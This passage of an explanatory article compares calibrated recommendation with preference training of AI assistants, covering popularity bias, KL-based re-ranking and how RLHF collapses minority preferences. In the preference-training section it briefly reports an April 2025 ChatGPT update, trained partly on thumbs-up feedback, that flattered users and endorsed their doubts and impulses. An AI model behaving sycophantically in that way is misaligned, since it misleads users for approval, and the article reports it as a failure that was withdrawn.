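# What calibrated recommendation teaches about keeping minority tastes in AI assistants' outputs

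## How recommenders and assistants learn from users, and what a minority taste is

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue to show each person, such as films on a streaming service, posts in a social feed or products in a shop. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model trained further to answer requests in ways people find useful. Both learn from records of what people preferred, and both can leave uncommon tastes out of their output.

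Recommender researchers address one form of this problem with calibrated recommendation, which matches the mix of categories in a list to the mix in the person's own history. Steck (2018), then at Netflix, named the idea in *Calibrated Recommendations*. In a survey with the same short title, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) reviewed 53 papers on it. How much of that work applies to assistants depends on how each kind of system learns.

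### Learning from past choices

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of all users. It doesn't need descriptions of the items. If people who watched films A and B usually then watched C, the recommender will probably suggest C to someone who has watched A and B.

The records are either explicit feedback, such as star ratings, or implicit feedback, which is ordinary behaviour such as purchases, plays and clicks. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful but harder to interpret. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, describes a television recommender built from viewing logs alone and the problems with such logs. The logs don't record dislikes, since a viewer who never watched a show may have hated it or never heard of it. They may include hours when the television was on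 but the viewer was asleep. Hours watched are also a poor measure of how much someone likes a programme, because a series they quite like takes up more viewing time than a favourite film seen once.

Their method handles this by splitting each record into a preference and a confidence. Let r be the number of times a viewer watched a show in full (0.7 if they saw 70% of it). The preference is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence is 1 + αr, and α = 40 worked well in their tests. With that value, a show the viewer never watched is very weak evidence of no interest (confidence 1), and a show watched twice is strong evidence of interest (confidence 81). The algorithm then assigns every viewer and every show a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 200. To predict a viewer's preference for a show, it multiplies their two lists pair by pair and adds up the products. It chooses the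 numbers so that these predictions come as close as possible to the recorded preferences, with errors weighted by confidence. The same calculation gives predictions for shows the viewer has not seen, and the system recommends the K shows with the highest predictions.

Ranking by predicted score is still standard practice. In the For You feed of the social network X, a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. This kind of ranking scores each item separately, so it does not check whether the list as a whole is balanced unless designers add a step for that.

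### Learning from comparisons

Assistants get much of their style from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Engineers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences between answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, but it is the part that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to write down, so most questions of taste arise there.

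The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns scores into the odds of winning a comparison. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The odds of picking A over B depend only on the difference between their rewards, so equal rewards give even odds. If people pick A in 70% of comparisons, the best-fitting rewards differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At this point, the 70:30 split can still be recovered from that difference.

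The split can disappear in the next step. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible output, and training pushes it towards the outputs that earn the most reward on average. If A scores even slightly higher than B, the policy that earns the most reward answers A every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Plain reward maximisation leads the model to always give the majority's answer, and a shift of a couple of percentage points in opinion would lead it to always give the other.

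Information is also lost earlier, when standard practice fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the result as a model that reflects the preferences of the population. If 70% of the pooled comparisons favor response A, it could be that seven people in ten always prefer A, or that every person prefers A seven times in ten. The pooled reward is the same in both cases.

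Usually the comparisons come from annotators whom a company pays and instructs. Companies have also begun to train on engagement data, the records of what users did with what they saw. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer from Meta's chatbot a heart (a "Love" reaction), which about 0.1% of messages receive. They combined this reward with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily drew 28% more of them than the baseline. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. OpenAI thinks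 user feedback probably contributed, along with other changes in the update.

### A lesser interest and a minority taste

This literature uses "minority" for both lesser interests and minority tastes. A lesser interest is something a person likes but chooses less often than their main interests. A minority taste is a preference that few people hold, though it may be their main interest.

In Steck's standard example of a lesser interest, a viewer has played 70 romance films and 30 action films, and the system must recommend ten. If those proportions are the only information available, recommending romance for every slot is the most accurate choice and will be right 70% of the time. Guessing in proportion would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So a system built for accuracy recommends ten romances and no action films, although the viewer chooses action 30% of the time.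 This can happen even if action films are popular with millions of other people.

In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019) studied how recommenders treat users whose tastes few others share. They used MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million ratings of some 3,900 films by 6,040 people, and counted a film as popular if it was in the top 20% by number of ratings. The fifth of users with the smallest share of popular films in their histories formed a "niche" group, and more than half of the films they had rated were less popular ones. The researchers tuned several common algorithms to similar accuracy and used each to recommend ten films per person. Every method except random choice raised the share of popular films for every group, and the gap between histories and recommendations was largest for niche users. The size of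 the gap also depended on the algorithm, with SVD++ staying noticeably closer to people's histories than the rest.

A system can solve one of these problems without solving the other. If a viewer has watched 70 obscure romances and 30 obscure action films, a list of seven famous romances and three famous action films matches the genre proportions exactly but includes none of the obscure films the viewer prefers. Another viewer might have watched 70 silent films and 30 current comedies. Ten well-chosen silent films would serve a taste that hardly anyone shares, but would leave out comedies, which are this viewer's lesser interest and the main interest of half the country.

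Calibrated recommendation, as Steck framed it, protects each person's lesser interests, using that person's own history as the target. An assistant with a single policy for all its users has no such history to match. Kim and colleagues ask for shares that follow the population, to protect minority tastes. This is a different problem, even if much of the arithmetic is the same.

### Popularity bias

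Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, found no agreed definition of popularity bias. Some researchers use the term for any emphasis on popular items, while others use it only when a recommender shows popular items more than their share of users' choices warrants. The narrower definition is more useful here because the broader one would count any bestseller list as biased.

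It also separates two sources of imbalance. Demand is already uneven because some films are better, cheaper to watch or more heavily advertised, which Klimashevskaia and colleagues call the natural bias in the data. The system can then add its own skew. If a film accounts for 10% of plays, giving it 10% of recommendation slots preserves the existing skew, while giving it 25% adds 15 percentage points.

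Later work reports similar patterns. In *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), viewers who preferred niche films consistently received recommendations for popular films and none from the less popular part of the catalogue. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) reports that most of the algorithms it tested gave less accurate recommendations to readers with niche or diverse tastes than to other readers.

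These comparisons have a weakness, which Abdollahpouri and colleagues partly acknowledge. Niche users have rated more films than other users, and a person who watches enough films eventually runs out of famous ones, so some of what looks like unusual taste may just be heavy viewing. Heavy viewing seems unlikely to explain a list made up almost entirely of hits, but it does make the size of the gap hard to interpret.

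### The loop, and how to measure drift

So far the system has learned once, from a fixed set of records. A deployed system learns repeatedly, and its own outputs shape what it learns from. This cycle is the feedback loop, and it has four steps:

1. Output: the system shows a list or gives an answer.
2. Reaction: people play, skip, rate, reply or leave. They can react only to what the system showed them, a distortion known as exposure bias.
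3. Log: the company stores those reactions as engagement data.
4. Retraining: engineers fit the next version to the log, and that version's outputs begin the next round.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, describe the same cycle for recommenders as a loop between user, data and model. The software company Cursor now repeats this cycle as often as every five hours to train its AI coding model, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version, turns working programmers' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the result.

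To say whether shares have drifted, one needs a measure of distance between two sets of shares. The usual choice is Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With target shares p and actual shares q, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p × ln(p/q),

with one term in the sum for each category. It is zero when the shares agree and positive otherwise. For Steck's viewer the target is 70:30. If the list comes out at 80:20, then

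0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ −0.093 + 0.122 ≈ 0.028.

A miss of the same size in the other direction, 60:40, scores about 0.022. The score is somewhat higher when the smaller category loses share, and much higher when that category was already tiny. Cutting a genre from 2% to 1% scores about twenty times higher than cutting one from 50% to 49%. If a category disappears, the divergence is infinite. Steck avoids this by blending 1% of the target into the actual shares before comparing them. A list of ten romances then scores about 1.13, roughly forty times the figure for 80:20.

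KL divergence detects differences only in the categories someone has chosen to count, so the list of famous romances and famous action films would get a perfect score on genre. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach report that some researchers therefore calibrate on popularity as well. When training assistants, engineers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward, as Han and colleagues did, to keep the policy from drifting far from the starting model. This penalty softens the winner-take-all outcome that Kim and colleagues describe, but it pulls the policy towards the starting model, whose outputs may not resemble the population's shares.

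A system's shares may be right on the first day but not stay right after many rounds of output, reaction, log and retraining. If people's reactions mirror the shares exactly and retraining copies the log exactly, a 70:30 split stays at 70:30. But if each round raises the odds of the larger side by 5%, the split becomes roughly 86:14 after twenty rounds, or a little over four days at five hours a round. The 5% is invented, and it would take evidence to establish whether real systems tilt like this, and in which direction.

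Researchers hold four broad views on the problem. Steck and others in calibrated recommendation would set the proportions directly in the output by reordering each list until its mix matches the person's history. Kim and colleagues would have the model learn the proportions from preference data, so that the probability of an answer follows the share of people who like it best. A third view, which draws on the "rich get richer" effect that Chen and colleagues describe, is that feedback loops will undo fair shares however designers arrive at them. The fourth is that proportional shares are the wrong aim, and an assistant should instead adapt to each individual or focus on the group it serves worst.

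## The case for setting proportions in the output

One way to protect a person's lesser interests is to correct the recommender's list without changing the recommender itself. This is Steck's approach, and most of the papers that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach surveyed still follow it. The case for it is that a list can be one-sided even when the recommender's estimates of the person's tastes are correct.

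### How ranking crowds out a lesser interest

For Steck's 70:30 viewer, a system that knows only the genre shares is most accurate if it recommends nothing but romance, whatever kind of model the engineers use. Real systems also have information about individual films, so a second version of the example adds some. The chance that user u plays film i is the chance that the user picks the film's genre g, times the chance of picking that film within the genre:

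p(i|u) = p(g|u) × p(i|g).

In MovieLens 20M, a public set of 20 million film ratings, Steck found that people are about 2.1 times as likely to play the top film in a genre as the tenth. Suppose also that the top romance and the top action film are equally popular within their genres. For the 70:30 viewer,

p(tenth romance) / p(best action film) = (0.7 / 0.3) × (1 / 2.1) ≈ 1.11.

The viewer is still more likely to play the tenth romance than the best action film, so the most accurate list of ten again has no action films. The margin is thin, though, and with a history of 65:35 the ratio would be about 0.88 and at least one action film would make the list. The example shows that crowding out can happen with realistic numbers, but finding out how often it happens requires data.

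Steck then compares two ways of turning the same probabilities into a list, sampling and ranking. To sample, the system draws a genre at random according to the viewer's genre shares, draws a film from that genre, and repeats. These lists have the right proportions on average, but they are less accurate because an unlikely film sometimes lands near the top. Ranking films by probability is more accurate but loses the proportions, even if every probability is right. The imbalance arises when the probabilities are turned into a list, so Steck corrects it at that step.

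Accuracy per slot may also be the wrong goal. Suppose the viewer picks one film an evening and is in the mood for action on three evenings out of ten. A list of ten romances is no use on those three evenings, while a list of seven romances and three action films has something suitable every time. Accuracy per slot doesn't count this benefit. Steck adds that when several people share one account, the list can lose the interests of whoever watches least.

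### Re-ranking towards a target

The method needs a target, a measure of how far a list is from it, and a procedure for building a better list. The target p(g|u) is each genre's share of what the user has played:

p(g|u) = Σ w(u,i) × p(g|i) / Σ w(u,i),

where both sums run over the films in the user's history. Here p(g|i) is the part of film i that belongs to genre g, so a romantic comedy counts as half romance and half comedy. The weight w(u,i) allows recent plays to count for more. The realised share q(g|u) comes from the same formula applied to the recommended films, with weights that can depend on a film's position in the list.

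Miscalibration is the KL divergence between the two, after the 1% blending:

C(p, q) = Σ p(g|u) × ln(p(g|u) / q̃(g|u)), where q̃ = 0.99q + 0.01p.

The best list I of a given length is then the one that maximises

(1 − λ) × s(I) − λ × C(p, q(I)),

where s(I) is the sum of the recommender's own scores for the films in the list. The weight λ runs from 0, which returns the original ranking, to 1, which ignores the scores completely.

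Steck uses a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever film gives the highest value at that step. Checking every possible list would take too long, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten films from a hundred candidates.

In an invented example, a viewer's target is 70% romance and 30% action, the list has five slots, and λ is 0.5. The recommender has scored five romances at 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82, and two action films at 0.60 and 0.55. Ranking by score alone would give five romances. With λ at 0.5, both terms have the same weight, so lists can be compared by total score minus miscalibration.

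| Slot | If the next romance goes in | If the next action film goes in | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 − 1.134 = −0.234 | 0.60 − 2.865 = −2.265 | Romance |
| 2 | 1.78 − 1.134 = 0.646 | 1.50 − 0.081 = 1.419 | Action |
| 3 | 2.38 − 0.002 = 2.378 | 2.05 − 0.274 = 1.776 | Romance |
| 4 | 3.24 − 0.006 = 3.234 | 2.93 − 0.081 = 2.849 | Romance |
| 5 | 4.08 − 0.028 = 4.052 | 3.79 − 0.021 = 3.769 | Romance |

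An action film takes second place because a second romance would make the list entirely romance, and the penalty for that is far larger than the difference in scores. For the last slot, the choice is between four romances to one action film and three to two. Both are ten points off 70:30, so the higher-scoring romance takes the slot. At λ = 0.99, the default in Steck's experiments, the slight advantage of 60:40 over 80:20 outweighs the difference in scores, and the second action film takes the slot instead. The value of λ does not carry over from one system to another, because if a recommender's scores were five times as large, the same λ would give relevance five times the weight.

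Steck shows that the greedy list achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value on a closely related objective. The same guarantee holds for the first three films, the first four and so on, which helps when a screen shows only the top of the list. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2024), in *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention*, point out that this guarantee applies only if every position counts equally, although people give far more attention to the top. Once positions have different weights, an objective that uses KL divergence can be positive or negative, so a guarantee can't be stated meaningfully as a percentage of the optimum. They replace the objective with a measure that is never negative, and prove that a greedy algorithm gets at least two-thirds of the best value when each item has a single genre. For items that mix genres, a more complicated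 algorithm gets about 63%.

The idea of filling slots in proportion is older than Steck's paper. In *Diversity by Proportionality*, Dang and Croft (2012) took it from elections and applied it to web search. They argue that if 90% of the pages about "java" concern the programming language and 10% concern the island, then one result in ten should be about the island. They adapted the Sainte-Laguë method, which New Zealand uses to allocate seats in parliament. For each seat, the method calculates v/(2s + 1) for every party, where v is the party's votes and s is the number of seats it already has, and gives the seat to the party with the highest result.

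For the 70:30 viewer, the quotients start at 70 and 30, so romance gets the first slot. Its quotient then drops to 70/3, or about 23, so action gets the second. Romance takes the third and fourth, and at the fifth both quotients are 10. The order matches the table, with a tie at the point where the greedy choice depended on λ. The first ten slots hold seven romances and three action films.

The basic seat method picks a category first and then the best item in it, however poor that item is. Dang and Croft found that this matters when they tested their methods on 98 search queries. When the first 50 pages retrieved covered less than half of a query's subtopics, the methods made results worse more often than better. Over all the queries, their more flexible version, which lets one page count towards several subtopics, still scored 0.477 on their measure of proportionality, against 0.453 for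 the strongest competing method. But the test data had no figures for how popular each subtopic was, so they treated all subtopics as equally popular and did not test an uneven split like the 90:10 one in the java example.

Re-ranking films also depends on what the first stage finds. *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) distinguishes the genre mixes of the user's history, the candidates the recommender proposes, and the final list. Calibration can move the final list towards the history only by choosing from the candidates, and most studies take just the top 100. If none of those is a documentary, no value of λ will put one in the final list.

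### What calibration costs

Steck tested the method on MovieLens 20M, keeping ratings of four stars or more and treating each one as a play. This left about 10 million plays of 21,000 films by 140,000 people. The underlying recommender was the same general kind as the television system described earlier, and it represented each viewer and each film with 50 numbers. It learned from 99% of the plays, and Steck used the other 1% to measure recall, the share of those plays that appeared in the recommended list.

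| λ | Recall, top 10 | Miscalibration, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Miscalibration, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

For lists of ten films, λ = 0.2 removes nearly a third of the miscalibration with no measurable loss of recall, and λ = 0.5 removes about 60% with a loss of about 5%. Recall then falls steeply, and at λ = 0.99 the list contains fewer than half as many of the held-out films as the original did. Longer lists are much easier to calibrate. With 50 films, λ = 0.95 cuts miscalibration by 80% and recall by only 2%.

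Steck considers calibration important enough to justify a large λ, but these figures seem to support a moderate one for a list of ten. As a compromise, Steck also suggests starting with a small λ and raising it as the list grows. The top of the list would then stay close to the original ranking, and the lesser interests would appear further down.

The original lists served some users much worse than the averages suggest. Steck looked separately at the tenth of users whose lists were furthest from their histories. Documentaries made up about 3% of what these users had played but were almost absent from their top 50 recommendations. Westerns, musicals and IMAX films also nearly vanished for many of them, while action, adventure, crime and science fiction were mostly overrepresented. Re-ranking at λ = 0.99 brought every genre close to its proper share. Drama fell slightly below its share, which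 left room for smaller genres.

Those lists had 50 films. In a list of ten, one film is already 10%, which can be too much for a small interest. If all the other genres count as a single category, Steck's formula gives a list with one documentary a score of 0.036 for a viewer with a 3% interest in documentaries, and a list with none 0.109. Lower scores mean better calibration, so a calibrated list would include one. For a 1% interest the order reverses, with 0.070 for one documentary and 0.036 for none. Below roughly 1.6%, even a system that optimized only for calibration would leave the interest out of every list of ten.

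### Whether the history gives the right target

Everything so far uses the user's history as the standard. Steck warns that this can keep people in a filter bubble, because a list that exactly matches past interests has no room for new ones. The 70:30 viewer would never see a documentary. Diversity methods avoid this limit because they reward a list for including dissimilar items, but they aren't designed to keep the viewer's own proportions. If romance and action were the only genres, the most diverse list would be half romance and half action.

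Steck's remedy is to blend a second set of shares into the target:

p̄(g|u) = β × p₀(g) + (1 − β) × p(g|u).

The prior p₀ gives every genre a positive share, and β sets its weight. Steck suggests using either equal shares for all genres or the average shares across all users. MovieLens has 19 genre labels, so with equal shares and β = 0.1, each unseen genre gets about 0.5% of the target. Together the 17 unseen genres get about 9%, or roughly one slot in ten. With average shares, a genre that makes up 3% of everyone's viewing gets only 0.3%, and most of the share the prior adds goes to genres that are already popular. Steck recommends using a prior in practice but left it out of the experiments, so the results above don't show how well it works or what its drawbacks are.

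A history can also be too short to trust. If a viewer's true share of romance is 70%, the share in a random sample will typically be off by about 5 percentage points with 100 plays and about 14 with ten. Steck considered statistical tests that would allow for this, but exact tests can be too slow, so his method compares the shares directly and treats short and long histories as equally reliable. Naghiaei and colleagues object to this in *Towards Confidence-aware Calibrated Recommendation* (2022). They found that the shorter a person's history, the less closely the part used for training matched the part held back for testing. Their method gives calibration more weight for people with longer histories.

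This correction is sensible, but it gives people with short histories less protection for their lesser interests, and a new user has no history to calibrate to. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach list the problem of new users as unsolved.

The categories may describe taste poorly. Kaya and Bridge, in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations* (2019), note that genre labels don't exist in every domain, that people apply them inconsistently, and that "comedy" may have little to do with what a particular viewer finds funny. They instead grouped the items in each user's history by similar patterns of ratings or plays, and treated each group as an interest to keep in proportion. On film and music data, the methods that used these groups were the most precise of those compared, and their lists were better calibrated than the original recommender's.

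That result complicates the trade-off in Steck's table. Genre calibration may lose some accuracy because it forces lists to match categories that don't correspond to how people choose. Grouping items by similar audiences could also help the viewer whose history consists of obscure romances, since it might separate those from the famous ones, which a genre label can't do.

### Calibrating to popularity

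Calibrating on popularity addresses that problem more directly. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing the Multistakeholder Impact of Popularity Bias in Recommendation Through Calibration*, kept Steck's procedure but replaced genres with three levels of popularity. The "head" is the few most-rated items that together account for about 20% of all ratings, the "tail" is the many least-rated items that account for another 20%, and the "middle" is the rest. In MovieLens 1M, the head is 111 films, less than 3% of the catalogue. If a viewer's history is 20% head, 40% middle and 40% tail, the recommended list should have the same mix.

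They also changed the measure to Jensen-Shannon divergence, which takes the midpoint between two sets of shares and averages each set's KL divergence from that midpoint. It is always finite, so it needs no blending when a group is missing from the list.

*User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* compares this version, which the researchers call Calibrated Popularity, with other corrections. On the film data, Calibrated Popularity cut the average gap between a user's history and their list from 0.368 to 0.152. Precision, the share of recommended films that were in the held-out ratings, fell from 0.327 to 0.289. On album data from the music service Last.fm, the gap fell from 0.466 to 0.246 and precision fell from 0.076 to 0.071.

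The comparison also showed that recommending more of the catalogue can do little for people with unusual tastes. One competing method was designed to even out how often each item appeared. It recommended 52% of the films to at least one person, against 28% for Calibrated Popularity, but its gap between histories and lists was 0.302, about twice that of Calibrated Popularity. It reached 52% partly by recommending many films only a few times each. Another method, which guaranteed space to less popular films, helped fans of blockbusters more than viewers with niche tastes. Calibrated Popularity kept the gap low for both groups.

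In the doctoral thesis *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri (2020) found that coverage of the catalogue rose quickly until λ reached about 0.2 and then mostly levelled off. Beyond that point, the method gave more exposure to less popular films that were already in some lists, but added few new ones. The extra exposure can still matter to filmmakers. In the 2020 experiments on film data, one common algorithm gave half of its recommendations to the work of three directors, and calibrating on popularity spread the recommendations more widely.

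This is the closest calibrated recommendation comes to protecting minority tastes, and the protection is only partial. Abdollahpouri and colleagues give the example of a documentary and a film noir that are equally obscure. A viewer may love one and dislike the other, but both count the same towards the target. Calibrated Popularity makes room for obscure films but still relies on the recommender's scores to choose the right ones. Those scores are probably least reliable for films that few people have rated. Some later researchers therefore calibrate twice, first on popularity and then on genre.

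### Later methods, and tests of a single list

Since 2018 researchers have changed almost every part of Steck's procedure. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe versions that replace the greedy algorithm with integer programming or a network-flow calculation, which can search more thoroughly for a good list. One such method fills the first slot for every user, measures miscalibration across the whole system, and then moves on to the second slot. These more thorough searches take longer to compute. In one comparison the network-flow method was the slowest, followed by integer programming, and Steck's algorithm was much faster than both.

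Others build calibration into training by adding the divergence to the quantity that the model is trained to minimise, so the recommender produces balanced lists without a separate step. A third group sets a different λ for each person, on the grounds that people differ in how closely they want recommendations to match their past. Personal values of λ have improved results with some recommenders but not all.

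Even the choice of KL divergence is open to question. In a benchmark of 57 distance measures on film data, the same four consistently did best, and neither KL nor Jensen-Shannon was among them. In the same benchmark, making the genre shares add up to one improved both precision and calibration over Steck's version.

It is hard to say which of these methods is best because nobody has compared most of them on the same data with the same underlying recommender. Nearly every paper in the survey uses film data, and more than a quarter don't report how they divided their data into training and test sets. Papers also tend to report averages over all users, so a method can look successful while some users get lists that are less accurate, less varied or worse calibrated than before.

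Almost all of this evidence also comes from one kind of test. Researchers take a fixed history, hide part of it, produce one list per person and compare that list with the hidden part. In the survey, 88% of the papers relied on stored data in this way, and only one tried calibration in a live product. A film the viewer never came across counts as a miss in such a test, even if they would have loved it, so calibration's apparent loss of accuracy may be partly an artefact of the test.

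The test also stops after the first list, before any feedback loop can start. In a deployed system, the target could shift even if every list matched it exactly.

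## The case for learning proportions from preference data

Re-ranking needs a list to rearrange, but an assistant usually gives a single answer. On the second view, the policy itself should therefore match the population's proportions. Ordinary preference training falls well short of this, and better data alone would not fix it, because much of the loss of minority tastes happens when training turns scores into a policy.

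### From 51:49 to 100:0

If 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B, a model trained only to maximise reward will give answer A every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual KL penalty does not reliably prevent such distortions, even if the reward model captures people's preferences exactly.

With the penalty, the best policy has a known form:

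π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / c),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward and c is the weight on the penalty. If c is 1 and the starting model gives A and B equally often, the policy reproduces the 51:49 split. If c is 0.1, the same rewards give 60:40, and a 70:30 split among people becomes more than 99.9% for A. The starting model's own leanings matter too. If 70% of people prefer A but the starting model gives it only 10% of the time, then even with c at 1 the trained model gives A about 21% of the time.

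Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case where the smaller side almost disappears. They drew pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Before preference training, the models usually put nearly all of a pair's probability on one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But these were probabilities of exact wordings, and a long answer is less probable than a short one whatever it says, so the figures probably overstate how strongly the models favored one kind of answer over another.

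Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The policy that maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y) is

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

which for two answers is exactly the Bradley-Terry split. The plain version made OPT-1.3B produce near-gibberish, probably because most strings of words are meaningless and the bonus favours spreading over those as well. A second version limits the bonus to answers that the starting model finds plausible. It reduced the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. That is a real improvement, but the remaining gaps are large.

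Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not use rewards. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of all comparisons against any rival policy. With a 51:49 split in favor of A, that policy still always gives A. Suppose a policy gives A with probability p, and its rival always gives A. The policy ties when it gives A, which counts as half a win, and wins 49% of the time when it gives B. Its win rate is 0.5p + 0.49(1 − p), which is below one half unless p is 1.

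### The voting rules inside the training methods

With three or more possible answers, reward-based training does not always choose even the majority's favourite. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to pooled comparisons ranks the answers by Borda score, which is an answer's average share of wins against the other answers. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, the model predicts as many total wins for each answer as it actually had. Predicted wins rise with reward, so an answer that won more often must have a higher reward.

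Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red has 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Training would therefore favour red, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

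Red wins because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that the Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others dislike. This is bad for many minority tastes, since many people may rank a minority's favourite answer last.

These results assume that each answer can have its own independent score. A real reward model scores all answers with one shared set of parameters, which can make the problem worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) reports that Bradley-Terry training and broad generalisations of it fail basic requirements from voting theory. In one constructed case from this line of work, the reward model ranks an answer that every annotator prefers below the alternative.

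Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning corresponds to a different voting rule, called maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other assignment beats it on average in head-to-head votes. If one option beats every other by a majority, as blue does in the colour example, it is the Condorcet winner and the lottery gives it all the probability. The lottery spreads its probability only when there is no such winner. Suppose three people rank the colours red-blue-green, green-red-blue and blue-green-red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one, and the lottery gives each colour a third.

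A policy trained this way can be random, but the randomness reflects cycles in the votes. A population that splits 51:49 has no cycle, so the policy never returns what the 49% prefer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a merit because they think a model should return blue when most people prefer blue.

### How narrow assistants' outputs are

The theory predicts that trained assistants will give too little variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in 25 language models, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. It converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these to score how similar the answers were, with near-identical texts scoring close to 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers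 from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. The paper compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, though its revised text presents this only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison on the same data, with pairs of answers that respond to one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs passed 0.8 even under a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect survives,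 but it is much smaller than it first looked.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which the models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. Of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest included dozens of less common images. Of the answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used the river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

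Neither study shows that assistants are narrower than people, since "time is a river" is a very old human metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. When they asked the models to avoid clichés or the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, though the number of distinct ideas did not reliably rise. This suggests that the models can still give some of the less common answers but rarely do so by default.

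There is better evidence that reward models handle disagreement poorly. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely where raters disagreed, and also where they rated the answers about equally good. Minority tastes are most likely to matter in those cases.

Narrow outputs can also distort the next round of preference data, because annotators can choose only between the answers they see. This is an instance of exposure bias, and a fairer training objective would not remove it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people's preferences vary much more than the answers of many leading models, so the usual way of collecting comparisons misses even well-known differences in values, including some that follow political divides. Standard training methods could learn preferences better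 when annotators saw deliberately dissimilar answers.

### What comparisons reveal about shares

Kim and colleagues group people by their first choice. Let w(i) be the share of people whose first choice is option i, and π(i) the probability that the policy gives that option. Their measure of proportionality, α, is the smallest value of π(i)/w(i) across all options. A value of 1 means every group gets its exact share. At 0.5, the worst-served group sees its favourite half as often as its share warrants, and at 0 some group never sees its favourite. The measure uses only first choices, so it doesn't reflect whether a group's second choice is popular.

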